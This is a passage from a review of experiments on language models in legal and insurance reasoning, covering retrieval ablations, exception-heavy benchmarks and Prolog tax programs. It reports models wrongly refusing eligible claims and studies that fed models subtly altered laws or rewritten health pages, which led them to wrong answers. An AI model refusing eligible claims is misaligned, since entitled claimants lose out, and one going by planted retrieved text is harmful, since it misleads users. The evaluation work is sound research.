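GPT-5.6-Sol reaches the correct verdict but misjudges at least one rule in 48.20% of all claims. It gets the verdict and every rule right in only 31.85%, and gets every rule right but the verdict wrong in another 5.05%. Applying the experts' formula to the model's own rule judgments would correct all the verdicts in that last group. It could also make some of the correct verdicts in the first group wrong, because the formula would carry over rule errors that had not affected the model's separate verdict. Systems that encode policies as programs face the same trade-off.

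### What the rule texts do and don't reveal about retrieval

For each rule judgment, the model received the claim file and the text of that one rule. For the module and payout questions, it received the claim file but not the rule texts or its own earlier answers. The rule scores therefore correspond to a perfect search, where *r* is 1, and the 95.48% is a value of *a* for a single rule. The payout scores are closer to those of a system that doesn't look up the rules.

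The drop from 95% to 80% can't be attributed to missing text alone, because the questions also differ. Judging whether a loss falls in the waiting period is much easier than adjudicating the claim, and a rule's text also indicates which point matters. A fair test of retrieval would ask the same payout question with and without the rules, but *InsClaimBench* has no such comparison. Its experts had the rules and the calculation formulas throughout, so their 96.79% on payout decisions isn't directly comparable with the models' scores either.

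The results show a limit to what retrieval could achieve alone. Even when given the right text for every rule, the best model made at least one mistake in 63% of claims.

### Exceptions to exceptions

Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, also removed the need to search by giving each model the complete governing text and the facts as a list of labelled values. They tested the models on exceptions that have their own exceptions. Their 225 scenarios cover two requirements for British citizenship (knowledge of life in the UK and English language), an invented law on certifying spacecraft crews, and an invented insurance policy for construction projects.

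The spacecraft law requires 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, unless the mission is orbital. Anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt regardless. Put together, an applicant passes this requirement if

(500 hours **and** licence) **or** (aged 60+ **and** not orbital) **or** 1,000 hours

A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence passes by the last route. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both rejected this applicant in all three runs, apparently treating the veterans' exemption as if it depended on age. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 correctly accepted the applicant each time.

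The construction policy has more layers of exceptions. It covers damage that a defective part causes to other property, but not damage done just to reach the defect. For projects of £100 million or more, it also covers that access damage, unless the defect is in the design. The design exception doesn't apply to projects of £500 million or more. In March, GPT-5.4 refused a claim on a project worth exactly £500 million and accepted an otherwise identical one at £800 million.

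| Model | Spacecraft errors, March | Spacecraft errors, April | Construction errors, March | Construction errors, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 68 | – | 2 of 58 | 0 of 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 0 of 68 | – | 0 of 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 of 68 | 1 of 68 | – | 0 of 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 68 | 8 of 68 | – | 2 of 74 |
| GPT-5-mini | 17 of 68 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4.1-mini | – | – | 12 of 58 | 9 of 74 |

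The leading models made no mistakes on the citizenship questions, which have shallower exceptions. Every error in the March tests was a wrongful refusal, and exceptions exist for people who do not qualify by the ordinary route.

In March, Claude Opus 4.6 failed its seven spacecraft scenarios in all 70 repeated attempts, so a majority vote would have returned the same wrong answers with apparent confidence. A month later, six of the seven errors had disappeared under the same model name and prompt. Chance is a very unlikely explanation after 70 straight failures. Simpson and colleagues conclude that the provider changed the model without notice, which is plausible. But their own test software had previously cut off some of GPT-5.3's answers and scored them as errors, and they withdrew another finding that they couldn't reproduce.

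By April the strongest models had nearly perfect scores on the original test, so the team wrote 20 harder construction scenarios. GPT-5.4 answered all 20 correctly when told to reason a little before answering. At their default settings, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each missed one, and Claude Opus 4.7 missed two. All three missed the same scenario, approving a claim that should be refused according to the reference answer. The team takes this as a shared reasoning failure. It could also mean that the clause is ambiguous, because the reference answer comes from the lead author, who is not a lawyer, and no construction-insurance professional has checked it.

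The study's three authors also have a stake in the outcome, because they all belong to Aethis, a company that develops the alternative they propose. In this "Eligibility Module", a language model drafts the rules and a solver applies them. The module answered all 225 scenarios correctly, but this was close to guaranteed because its own rules define the correct answers, so the models' errors are more informative than the module's score.

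### Better instructions and a public benchmark

Simpson and colleagues tried an obvious remedy, which is to warn the model about exceptions. They told Claude Opus 4.6 to evaluate each exemption independently. Wrongful refusals on the spacecraft scenarios fell from 7 to 4, but wrongful approvals rose from 0 to 20, including one applicant with 499 flight hours, and accuracy fell from 90% to 65%. The instruction barely changed GPT-5.4's answers, adding one error. This is good evidence that a plausible instruction can backfire, but the team tested only one rewritten prompt, so it is weak evidence that no instruction would work. They have planned but not yet run tests of three others (worked examples, self-criticism, and judging each route separately).

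The team also compared the module with three models on LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks. In this version, a language model reads each case and fills in the facts, and the solver applies the rule. The module answered 94.8% of 949 cases from nine tasks correctly, about 3 percentage points more than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2 points more than Claude Opus 4.7. Both differences are statistically significant.

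The module's lead depends partly on the choice of tasks. The team chose three of the nine because they suited the module, and refined the module's guidance while looking at cases that later counted towards the score. Those three tasks contain only 99 of the 949 cases but account for 21 of the module's net lead of 29 over Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the other six tasks, which were drawn at random, the module's lead over either Claude model could be due to chance.

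The module's much larger lead over GPT-5.4 is weak evidence about reasoning. On one task, spotting promises not to sue, GPT-5.4 answered "yes" to nearly everything when the prompt included worked examples, and scored 53.9%. Without the examples it scored 92.9%. Only the prompt's format changed, not the law or the facts, and a test with one fixed prompt would miss this kind of brittleness.

### Changing the law and keeping the facts

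The spacecraft and insurance tests depend on the model having correct text. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) also tested models with incorrect text. They built 1,127 multiple-choice questions from pairs of European Union laws in which one repeals, corrects, extends or otherwise affects the other. Seven models answered each question with no text, with the two genuine laws, and with subtly altered versions of those laws.

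One question is which rules govern catches of saithe and herring on 30 December 1983, after a new regulation has come into force. The new regulation takes over the rules for saithe only, so an older regulation still governs herring. The altered version adds the word "UNIFORM" to the title, inserts a clause covering all fishing voyages, and moves the herring provisions out of their usual place. A reader would now conclude that the new regulation covers both fish.

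| Model | No text | Genuine laws | Altered laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

Guessing among four options would score 25%, so most of these models did worse than chance with altered laws. They chose the wrong answer that the altered text was written to support, even though the prompt warned that details might be misleading. Here, *b* in the previous section's formula is far below closed-book accuracy. For GPT-OSS 120B, supplying text would raise overall accuracy only if the text were genuine more than 62% of the time. That threshold is an extreme case, because an ordinary failed search returns irrelevant or outdated text rather than text designed to deceive.

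Molfetta and colleagues call the models' reliance on the altered laws sycophancy, meaning excessive deference to a source that looks authoritative. Whether this is bad behavior is debatable, because a lawyer who had only the altered pages might well give the same answer, and a retrieval system is useful because the model relies on what it retrieves. The paper also reports that larger models are more easily misled. Llama-3.1 8B did resist the altered laws best, but it also gained least from the genuine ones, so it may be less influenced by any text it is given.

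The paper's contrast between law and medicine is also inconsistent across models. Four of the seven models did worse with altered text on medical questions than on legal ones. Every model either dates from 2025 or earlier or ran with little reasoning, and other AI models, rather than lawyers, checked a sample of the questions.

Real law from the wrong date does less damage on average. In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) gave 13 models decided cases from Thai courts, with either the statute in force on the day of the decision or today's version. In one case from 2014, a woman claimed her late sister's old-age lump sum from the social security fund. The court refused because the section then in force did not list siblings among the heirs. An amendment in 2015 added them, and a model that read the current text awarded her the money.

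Giving the models today's text of the amended sections lowered their scores by an average of only 0.25 points on the Thai Bar Council's ten-point scale. Scores didn't fall when an amendment only reworded the law, but they fell by 0.45 points when it changed the rule and by 0.79 points when the legislature had since repealed the law. Checking citations doesn't catch the use of the wrong version, because an amended section usually keeps its number. About half of the 156,650 Thai decisions that Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked cite law that has since changed.

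Models that answer from training can also give outdated answers after a law is amended. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three chatbots on 60 questions about Indian contract law. The chatbots scored 80% to 100% on established topics such as offer and acceptance. On ten questions about specific relief and the 2018 amendments, ChatGPT got seven right, Perplexity six and Meta AI five. Ten questions is a very small sample, and these may have been harder for reasons unrelated to the amendments.

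### What tidy cases leave out

Every claim in *InsClaimBench* contains evidence that settles each rule as true or false. In a real file, the hospital form may be missing, or the claimant's letter may contradict the doctor's note about when the symptoms began. A claims handler would then ask for more documents. The benchmark accepts only a verdict, so it can't test whether a model would abstain in such cases. Its files are also plain text, while real ones contain photographs and scanned bills. Simpson and colleagues simplified the task further by supplying facts such as the project's value and the origin of the defect as ready-made entries, which leaves no room to misread a document.

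These gaps suggest that models would do worse on real files, but the mix of cases suggests they would do better. Nine in ten of the benchmark's claims are variants built to reverse a particular rule, while an insurer's ordinary workload probably has many more routine, undisputed claims. A 20% error rate on the benchmark could correspond to 5% or 40% in practice.

An insurer could test a model on its own closed files, but past decisions include its handlers' mistakes, and a model that avoids them might be marked wrong. Real files are also harder to alter than invented claims. Whoever writes an invented claim can change an accident to an illness and know that everything else stays the same. Making that change in a real file would also mean changing the ambulance report, the prescriptions and the dates, and someone would have to decide again what the insurer owed.

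## Experiments that add or remove retrieved text

A researcher can measure the effect of retrieval by giving the same model the same questions with and without retrieved text. If nothing else changes, the difference in score is the effect of retrieval. Often something else changes too, usually the prompt, and some of the largest published gains look smaller after accounting for it.

### Predicting judgments in Chinese criminal cases

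Peng and Chen (2024), in *Athena*, made this comparison by having a model name the charge in 256 cases from CAIL2018, a public collection of Chinese criminal cases. Their system retrieves candidate charges instead of statutes. Its index contains a definition and a short example case for every charge in the collection, all written by a language model. Given the facts of a new case, the system returns the charges whose descriptions are most similar to them. The facts match an example case better than they match the name of a charge alone. Adding the descriptions raised the share of cases with the right charge among the top five by about ten percentage points.

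GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, named the right charge in 57% of cases with a bare prompt and in up to 95% with Athena, depending on the number of retrieved candidates. But Athena's prompt also tells the model to set out the legal norms and the facts before it answers. With that prompt and no candidates, GPT-4o scored 81%, so retrieval added at most 14 of the 38 percentage points gained.

Even those 14 points may not carry over to a system that retrieves statutes. Peng and Chen built the index from the dataset's own labels, so the model chooses among the exact answers that count as correct instead of answering an open question. The figures are also rough, since GPT-3.5 scored 43% with all 68 charges as candidates in one experiment and 80% with 64 of them in another.

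Pang, Han and colleagues (2026) report a larger effect in *Legal-R1*. They tested Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on two collections of Chinese legal tasks, LawBench and LexEval. Its average score rose from 27.85% to 55.91% when they added hybrid retrieval, which combines keyword and vector search. The score averages the benchmarks' own measures with grades from another language model, so it isn't a plain accuracy.

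The full system, Legal-R1, splits the work among three models. The first decides at each turn whether to search the statutes, search past cases or stop, and writes the query. The second reranks the statutes for the stated purpose, such as finding an exception, and summarises the cases. The third writes the answer. The searchable collection contains about 49,500 articles of laws and judicial interpretations and 53,277 criminal judgments.

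One test question asks whether a debtor who misses a court's 25-day deadline is automatically blacklisted. The first search found a rule that depends on the debtor's ability to pay. The system then searched in turn for the definition of that ability, exemptions and a precedent, and correctly answered that blacklisting isn't automatic. A single search on the original question could easily have missed the definition or the exemptions. Pang and colleagues then trained the first model to search this way, which raised the average to 60.28%.

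Some benchmark questions favour retrieval almost by definition. In one LawBench task, 500 questions ask for the text of a named provision, and 364 of the answers improved with retrieval and reranking. Without retrieval, a trained model recited an old version of Article 14 of China's consumer protection law that lacked the clause on personal information. It also recited Article 32 when asked for Article 36 of another law.

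Even so, retrieval probably didn't double the score by itself. In the run that scored 55.91%, the system averaged only 0.35 search turns per question on LawBench, so it searched on about a third of the questions at most. The LawBench score rose by 27 points. For retrieval alone to produce that rise, it would have had to add almost 80 points, on average, to each question on which the system searched. Either the count leaves out some searches, or another part of the set-up, such as the separate model that writes the answer, also helped.

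*LegalEvolver* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) started from the same Qwen3-8B and found that access to a search engine added very little. The model had to predict the law article, charge and prison term in 3,000 Chinese criminal cases. It could search the criminal code, past cases, judicial interpretations and sentencing guidelines, and received at most four short extracts per search. With search, its overall score rose from 43.7 to 45.2. BERT, a much older and smaller kind of model trained on past cases, scored 56.8 without search.

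The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. The library contains the answer to a question about the text of Article 14, but a model deciding between theft and fraud can retrieve both provisions and still choose the wrong one.

Yang and colleagues blame much of the failure on poor queries. In their example, a defendant borrows someone's phone and runs off with it. The issue is whether the victim meant to hand over the property or only to lend it, but a search for the elements of fraud returns the general rule and misses this. A better query includes the facts that the defendant borrowed the phone and ran off, along with the distinction between theft and fraud.

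They trained the model to write such queries by comparing runs on the same case that led to better and worse predictions. A language model turned the differences between the queries into scoring criteria, and the system rewarded queries that met those criteria. The team revised the criteria as the model improved. The finished system, LegalEvolver, scored 61.5.

Removing the rewards for good queries lowered this score by 1.6 points, and freezing the criteria lowered it by 1.2. Removing all training lowered it by 14.3 points, and the first stage alone, in which the model learned from successful runs, recovered about 11 of those. All these ablations kept the search tools, so they measure the effect of training, not retrieval. They suggest that better queries help a little and learning from successful runs helps much more.

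### Exam answers in Germany and Poland

A law exam can require a complete opinion rather than the single label needed to predict a charge. *GPBam* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) uses 81 cases from a German course that prepares students for the state examination in public law. The facts of a case are about 900 words long and mention four provisions on average, while the reference solution is about 7,000 words long and cites 52. A model therefore has to identify most of the relevant law itself.

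Before each search, a language model rewrites the case as three to five legal concepts or questions. Searching with these found three times as many of the cited provisions as searching with the raw facts. The system runs a keyword search and a vector search for each concept, merges the rankings, and gives the essay-writing model the top ten passages or, in some set-ups, the top fifty. The index covers 113,362 provisions of federal and Bavarian law.

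Seven models wrote essays without statutes and with eight different retrieval set-ups. They also wrote essays in an oracle condition, in which the researchers supplied the provisions that the reference solution cites. An oracle shows what a nearly perfect search would be worth. This one covered 91% of the cited provisions, because the rest weren't in the index. Scores are out of 100:

| Model | No statutes | Basic hybrid search, ten passages | Best of eight set-ups | Oracle |
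|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43.8 | 45.1 | 47.9 | 47.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 32.9 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6 | 28.5 | 32.7 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 30.6 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 35.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 29.8 | 29.3 | 32.4 | 35.6 |
| Magistral-Small | 23.3 | 21.5 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 22.0 | 19.5 | 22.9 | 25.2 |

The "best of eight" column overstates the benefit of retrieval, because the best of eight noisy results will usually beat the baseline by chance alone. For three of the seven models, no set-up gave a significant improvement.

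The search found few of the cited provisions. Basic hybrid search found 3.5% of them, while a perfect choice of ten passages would have found about 19%. The best set-up with fifty passages found only 24%. One cause is that exam cases raise doctrines that statutes seldom name, such as a builder's duty to show consideration for neighbours. Zubaer and colleagues found such doctrinal terms in 38.5% of court decisions but only 0.39% of statute passages. Asking a language model to name the likely provisions from memory, then looking them up by number, found 9% of the cited provisions without any search.

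These models had more trouble applying the law than finding it. The oracle removed search errors by giving them the relevant text, but scores rose by only 2 to 6 points. Even with that text, the models cited fewer than half of the provisions in the reference solutions.

The strongest models might respond differently to retrieved text. Zubaer and colleagues left Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash out of the retrieval tests because of cost. These two scored 76 and 67 without any statutes. They may use supplied text better than the other seven models, or they may need it less because they already know more of it. Across 32 models, those that could recite statutes accurately also tended to write better essays.

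The instructions also differed between the conditions, because the retrieval prompt warned that the statutes supplied might be incomplete or irrelevant. To check whether this affected scores, the researchers gave three models the retrieval prompt with the names of the right provisions but not their wording. Scores changed by less than 0.6 points, so the oracle's gains seem to come from the text of the law.

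The grading raises a more serious doubt, because three language models did it without any human examiners. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly such grading can go wrong. The researchers entered three models in the 2025 exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The exam has 50 multiple-choice questions and a written judgment, and the official jury marked the models' work.

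For the multiple-choice part, the team compared closed-book answers with two kinds of retrieval. Basic retrieval compares the question with every article of the relevant laws and supplies the ten closest. Full retrieval rewrites the question and searches judgments, official summaries and a commentary on the procurement law, combining keywords with vectors. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, using the version of basic retrieval that includes the answer options in the query:

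| Model | Old exams, closed-book | Old exams, basic | Old exams, full | 2025, closed-book | 2025, basic | 2025, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77.9 | 80.7 | 88.4 | 72 | 84 | 74 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.5 | 67.5 | 85.1 | 64 | 54 | 40 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 65.9 | 67.1 | 77.4 | 64 | 78 | 70 |

On 249 questions from earlier years, full retrieval was clearly best, so the team used it in the real exam. There, GPT-4.1 got only one more answer right with full retrieval than closed-book, and Bielik, a Polish model, got three more. Claude scored 40% because it had time for only 30 questions in the hour, of which it got 20 right. Full retrieval makes many calls to the model for each question, and the provider limited how fast it would accept them.

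The team later tried basic retrieval, which did better than full retrieval for the other two models. The test had 50 questions, so chance could explain much of this reversal. The jury was unimpressed by all the scores, because a person with the statutes at hand should answer nearly every question correctly.

In the written part, all three models had full retrieval, including past judgments, while the human candidates worked from memory. The pass mark was 50 out of 100. GPT-4.1 scored 37, Claude 30 and Bielik 8, and every model got zero out of 30 for its use of legal provisions. The jury found citations of real articles that didn't apply and of articles that don't exist, so access to the law doesn't prevent invented citations. No model wrote a closed-book judgment, so the study can't show whether retrieval improved the writing or made it worse.

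Karp and colleagues then gave the same three judgments to GPT-4o, along with the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. GPT-4o scored them 88, 90 and 85, and gave each model 28 out of 30 for legal provisions. The three graders in the German study are newer than GPT-4o, and they gave zero to a well-written solution to the wrong case, so they can't be marking style alone. But when Claude Opus 5 regraded 21 of the German essays, it penalised invented provisions and reversed conclusions more heavily than those graders had. Graders that overlook such errors may underestimate how much retrieval helps by preventing them.

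### Checking what people say at a traffic stop

Retrieval did much more for a small model with a narrower task. In *CLAIMGATE*, Forcha, Kaje Kusumadhara and colleagues (2026) built a system that checks what people say about the law in conversation, for example when a driver misstates the rules on searching a car. It runs on a desktop computer with an ordinary graphics card, so no recording leaves the room. The system transcribes the speech and discards anything that contains no legal claim.

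The system then uses the claim itself as the search query. Its collection holds 5,742 subsections of Florida and Texas law and 22 summaries of federal court rulings, but it searches only federal law and the law of the state where the stop takes place. If nothing is similar enough, it outputs nothing. Otherwise it gives five rules to Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, which helps decide whether the claim is supported, contradicted or not covered. A serious error is a reversed verdict, where the system labels a true claim contradicted or a false one supported.

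The model never gives the verdict itself. It fills in four fields in order, and a few lines of ordinary code turn the last one into a verdict. Clause 4.2 of the invented health policy can illustrate this, with the claim "you don't need physiotherapy first if it's an emergency":

| Field | What the model must write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement | The claim as a plain rule, keeping every "not", "only" and number | An emergency waives the physiotherapy requirement |
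| Rule | One of the five rules, or none | Clause 4.2 |
| Quotation | The deciding words of that rule | "unless an emergency symptom is present" |
| Match | Same, different or unrelated | Same |

The code converts "same" to "supported", "different" to "contradicted", and "unrelated" to "not covered". If the model chooses no rule, the verdict is also "not covered". The software accepts only the five retrieved rules in the second field, so the model can't cite a rule it invented. The model can still choose the wrong rule or quote the wrong sentence from the correct rule.

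The test used 141 claims, of which 66 were true, 59 were false and 16 concerned matters outside the collection:

| Set-up | Correct | Serious errors | Claims given a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 59.6% | 20 | 68% |
| Five rules, model states the verdict | 78.7% | 13 | 77% |
| **Five rules, restate, quote and match (full system)** | **80.1%** | **5** | **72%** |
| Full system with one rule | 74.5% | 13 | 74% |
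| Full system with three rules | 73.8% | 14 | 72% |
| Full system with ten rules | 85.1% | 10 | 82% |
| Full system with the right rule always included | 85.8% | 7 | 79% |
| Full system with 75-word extracts | 75.9% | 15 | 78% |

Retrieval raised accuracy from 59.6% to 78.7%, nearly all of the total gain. It also cut serious errors from 20 to 13, which was less than half of the total fall. The other eight disappeared when the prompt also told the model to restate, quote and match. Ten of the 13 errors made with the simpler prompt contradicted a true claim, usually one with a negative such as "can't" or "don't need". When the model compares two plain statements, it doesn't have to work out whether a rule contradicts a negative.

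Forcha and colleagues credit this improvement to deriving the verdict in code. But the two prompts also differ in the restatement and the quotation, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the three changes. The code may matter least, since translating "different" into "contradicted" is trivial once the model has made the comparison.

The full system erred mostly on the side of caution. It got 113 claims right, called five true when they were false or false when they were true, and wrongly answered "not covered" for the remaining 23. Of those 23, 16 were false claims that it should have contradicted. It identified 66% of the false claims as false, compared with 75% for the model without retrieval. For a driver arguing with a police officer, "not covered" is probably better than a confident mistake, but it leaves a false belief uncorrected.

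Raising the number of retrieved rules from five to ten helped the system find the deciding rule more often and led it to give about 14 more verdicts. Correct answers rose from 113 to 120, and serious errors rose from five to ten. Accuracy counts a needless "not covered" and a reversed verdict as equal mistakes, so it improved even though reversed verdicts, the more harmful kind, doubled.

Supplying the right rule every time also raised accuracy without reducing serious errors, because most of the remaining errors were misreadings. The model once supported the claim that the speed limit in a Texas alley is 30 miles per hour while quoting a rule that sets it at 15. It also read a limit on window tint as a ban. These errors lower *a*, the term in the retrieval formula for accuracy when the rule is present, and better search can't fix them. A simple check that compares the numbers in the claim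 and the quotation would have caught the speed limit error.

The differences between five rules, ten rules and the guaranteed right rule are small enough to be due to chance. The full system's result of five errors may also partly reflect chance. Every other variant in the table made more errors, including those with slightly fewer or slightly more rules, and the plausible range for the full system is one to nine. A repeat of the test would probably find somewhat more than five errors, though still far fewer than 20.

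Serious errors tripled when the model saw only an extract of the 75 words that matched the search, without the rest of the section. The missing text often contained a definition or a qualification, as in the example where clause 4.2 was cut off before "unless".

Qwen2.5-14B, which has twice as many parameters as the smaller model, avoided all five of that model's serious errors but made 13 of its own, mostly by applying rules too strictly. It rejected the claim that the drink-driving limit in Florida is "point oh eight", although the rule it was given set the limit at 0.08. The team had developed the prompt with the smaller model and didn't adjust it for the larger one.

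On 148 claims about allergies, checked against official American health guidance, retrieval raised accuracy from 56.1% to 87.8% and again cut serious errors from 20 to five. In most of the closed-book errors, the model rejected true statements that rested on recent guidance, such as a 2023 change to the advice on flu vaccination for people allergic to eggs. The 75-word extracts did no harm here, probably because a paragraph of health guidance makes sense on its own more often than a subsection of a statute.

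The researchers wrote both sets of claims themselves, which is a weakness. They checked each claim against the collection, so nearly nine in ten of the legal claims have an answer in it. Real conversations would include many more questions about local ordinances, other states and matters that no statute settles. Real speech is also messier. In live trials, the speech recognition produced "drink white driving", and the system gave two different verdicts on the same speed limit in kilometres per hour. No clinician has reviewed the allergy answers. A 7-billion-parameter model also has relatively little legal knowledge, so a leading model would probably have a higher closed-book score and gain less from retrieval.

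### When retrieved text makes answers worse

The experiments so far gave models genuine law and guidance, but a search can also return something false. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, studied this with common health questions. They placed documents directly in the prompt instead of running a search. Some were helpful, some were harmful pages written by people, and some were helpful pages that a language model had rewritten to mislead, for instance by reversing a factual claim. They also worded the questions to assume the right answer, the wrong answer or neither.

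The rewritten documents made the models agree with the medical evidence much less often. Including a helpful document alongside them could preserve good answers. The models were less affected by false claims about COVID-19 than by false claims about other health topics, which Amirshahi and colleagues suggest is due to safety training on that subject.

Retrieving several independent sources therefore offers some protection in medicine. This is harder for an insurance claim, where a single policy governs and no second document can correct it. Altered European laws had a similar effect in tests by Molfetta and colleagues, where most models did worse than guessing.

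Athena shows that ordinary retrieval can also mislead a model. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 81% to 76% when it was given only the top candidate charge, which was correct in 70% of cases. If the model accepted nearly all the correct candidates, it got only a fifth to a third of the other cases right. Those cases were probably harder than average, but the wrong candidates also seem to have lowered accuracy substantially. With two candidates, accuracy rose to 89%.

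Accurate, relevant text can also do harm if it is incomplete. Joren and colleagues found that retrieval can make a model less willing to abstain, even when the passages don't contain enough to answer the question. Plausibly, any relevant-looking text makes the model more confident. Suppose the search returns clause 4.2 but not the policy's list of emergency symptoms. A model with no policy text might abstain on the claim of the woman with back pain, but given the clause, it might count 12 days of physiotherapy and reject the claim.

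CLAIMGATE produced a version of this mistake. When the team sent 50 sentences that made no legal claim straight to the model, six received a verdict. The model marked "license and registration please" as supported and cited a statute on vehicle registration. With the filter and the similarity check in place, three of the 50 still got through.

The design of the task can instead make a model more likely to abstain. CLAIMGATE, which always allows the answer "not covered", correctly gave it for all 16 claims outside its collection. In Fasolino's tests, an instruction to answer only from the context also made the small model more likely to abstain. Retrieval alone doesn't determine whether a model answers or abstains, so a developer has to test how often the whole system abstains when the governing rule is missing.

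### What an ablation isolates

An ablation measures the value of one part of a system given all the other parts, and that value can change when the other parts do. Pang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with and without retrieval, both before and after legal training. The benchmarks' own scores were:

| Benchmark | Untrained, no retrieval | Untrained, hybrid retrieval | Trained, no retrieval | Trained, hybrid retrieval |
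|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawBench | 24.7 | 52.0 | 26.2 | 57.1 |
| LexEval | 18.0 | 50.5 | 55.5 | 55.5 |

On LexEval, retrieval added 32 points to the untrained model's score and nothing to the trained model's. On LawBench, it added about 30 points to both. Researchers who tested only on LexEval could have concluded that retrieval is essential or useless, depending on which model they started with. Training and retrieval may both have shown the model what kind of answer scores well on LexEval, in which case much of the 32-point gain had little to do with the content of the law.

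An ablation also compares a system only with a weaker copy of itself, not with the other models a law firm or insurer could choose. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters and no retrieval, averaged 66.5% on the same two benchmarks, ahead of the full Legal-R1 system at 60.3%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded part of the test, including its own answers, but it also led on the benchmarks' own scores. The small Legal-R1 model with retrieval may still be the better choice for a firm that must keep its files on its own computers.

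Scores rarely reflect the extra tokens and time that retrieval uses. The full Legal-R1 system used about twice as many tokens per LawBench question as the simpler hybrid set-up, and its overall average was about four points higher. In the Polish exam, Claude left 20 questions unanswered because of the time retrieval took.

Most of these experiments also don't measure a practical benefit of retrieval, that a reader can check an answer against the rule it cites. Forcha and colleagues did score the citations. When CLAIMGATE correctly judged a claim supported or contradicted, it cited the rule that settles the claim 85% of the time and a different rule the rest of the time.

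## Experiments that run legal rules as programs

Models misread rules even when the right text is in the prompt, so several research teams have had them write code that a computer runs to apply the rules. Most of these teams use the same test set, SARA (Statutory Reasoning Assessment), because it already includes the rules and the facts of each case as code. To create it, Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2020), in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering*, simplified nine sections of the US federal tax code and translated them by hand into Prolog, the logic language of the 1986 British nationality program. They also translated the facts of 376 short invented cases. In 276 of these, the question is true or false, such as whether a subsection applies to Alice in 2017, and in the other 100 it is how much tax someone owes. The Prolog program answers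 every question correctly when given the translated facts.

### One tax case, from statute to result

In one SARA case, Alice and Bob file a joint return for 2018, when they earned $36,991 and $41,990. They take the standard deduction, which section 63 sets at $24,000 for them that year. For a couple in their range, section 1(a) sets the tax at $5,535 plus 28% of taxable income above $36,900. A simplified Prolog version looks like this:

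```prolog
% Tax for joint returns in one bracket of section 1(a)
joint_tax(Taxable, Tax) :-
    Taxable > 36900, Taxable =< 89150,
    Tax is round(5535 + 0.28 * (Taxable - 36900)).
```

% Facts: Alice's income
income_(alice_pay).
agent_(alice_pay, alice).
amount_(alice_pay, 36991).
start_(alice_pay, "2018-12-31").

% Query and result
?- tax(alice, 2018, Amount).
Amount = 10598.
```

The first fact declares an event, and the next three attach a person, an amount and a date to it. Bob's income, the marriage and the joint return need similar facts. To answer the query, Prolog works back through the rules for filing status, deductions and rates, and computes:

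36,991 + 41,990 − 24,000 = 54,981

5,535 + 0.28 × (54,981 − 36,900) = 10,597.68

OpenAI used this case to demonstrate GPT-4 on a livestream in March 2023. GPT-4 answered $10,597.68, and the presenter treated that as correct. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) explain in *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* that the couple's real tax would have been $6,216.72. SARA leaves out section 1(j), which lowered the rates for 2018 to 2025. When they added that section to the prompt, GPT-4 gave the correct amount. SARA's Prolog program would still return $10,598, a valid result from rules that do not match the law in force.

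GPT-4 answered 31 of the 100 tax questions to within a dollar of the reference answer. Blair-Stanek and colleagues examined the 22 answers that were off by at least 10% and found no arithmetic mistakes, only misread statutes. A correct program for the rules would therefore have helped with those 22 answers, but a calculator would not have.

Even the hand-written program had an error that its perfect score didn't reveal. *Connecting Symbolic Statutory Reasoning with Legal Information Extraction* (Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) reports a case in which Bob met the criteria to be Alice's dependent, but the reference answer assumed he didn't. Prolog returned the same wrong answer because it treats whatever it can't prove as false, which triggered an exception.

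### Direct answers against Prolog programs

Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, compared three ways of answering the 100 tax questions:

- **Direct.** The model reads the nine sections, the facts and the question, and works out the tax itself.
- **Own rules.** The model reads the same text and writes a Prolog program containing both the rules and the facts.
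- **Supplied rules.** The model receives SARA's hand-written rules and translates only the facts. It also sees five worked examples. To choose them, a small model ranks the other 99 cases by how closely their logical structure resembles the new one.

The system refuses a case if the program fails to run, returns something other than an amount, or takes more than ten seconds. In a stricter version, the model attempts each case twice and the system refuses unless the two answers agree. An answer counts as right only if it matches the reference amount to the dollar.

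Wrong answers differ greatly in what they cost a taxpayer, so Jurayj and colleagues also estimated the price at which a company could offer each system and cover its customers' losses. For *N* cases, with *y* the tax actually due and *ŷ* the system's answer:

cost per filer = (1/*N*) × the sum of the costs below

| Outcome | Cost of that case |
|---|---|
| The system refuses | $270 |
| Tax too high | *ŷ* − *y* |
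| Tax too low by more than $5,000 and more than 10% of *y* | 0.2 × (*y* − *ŷ*) |
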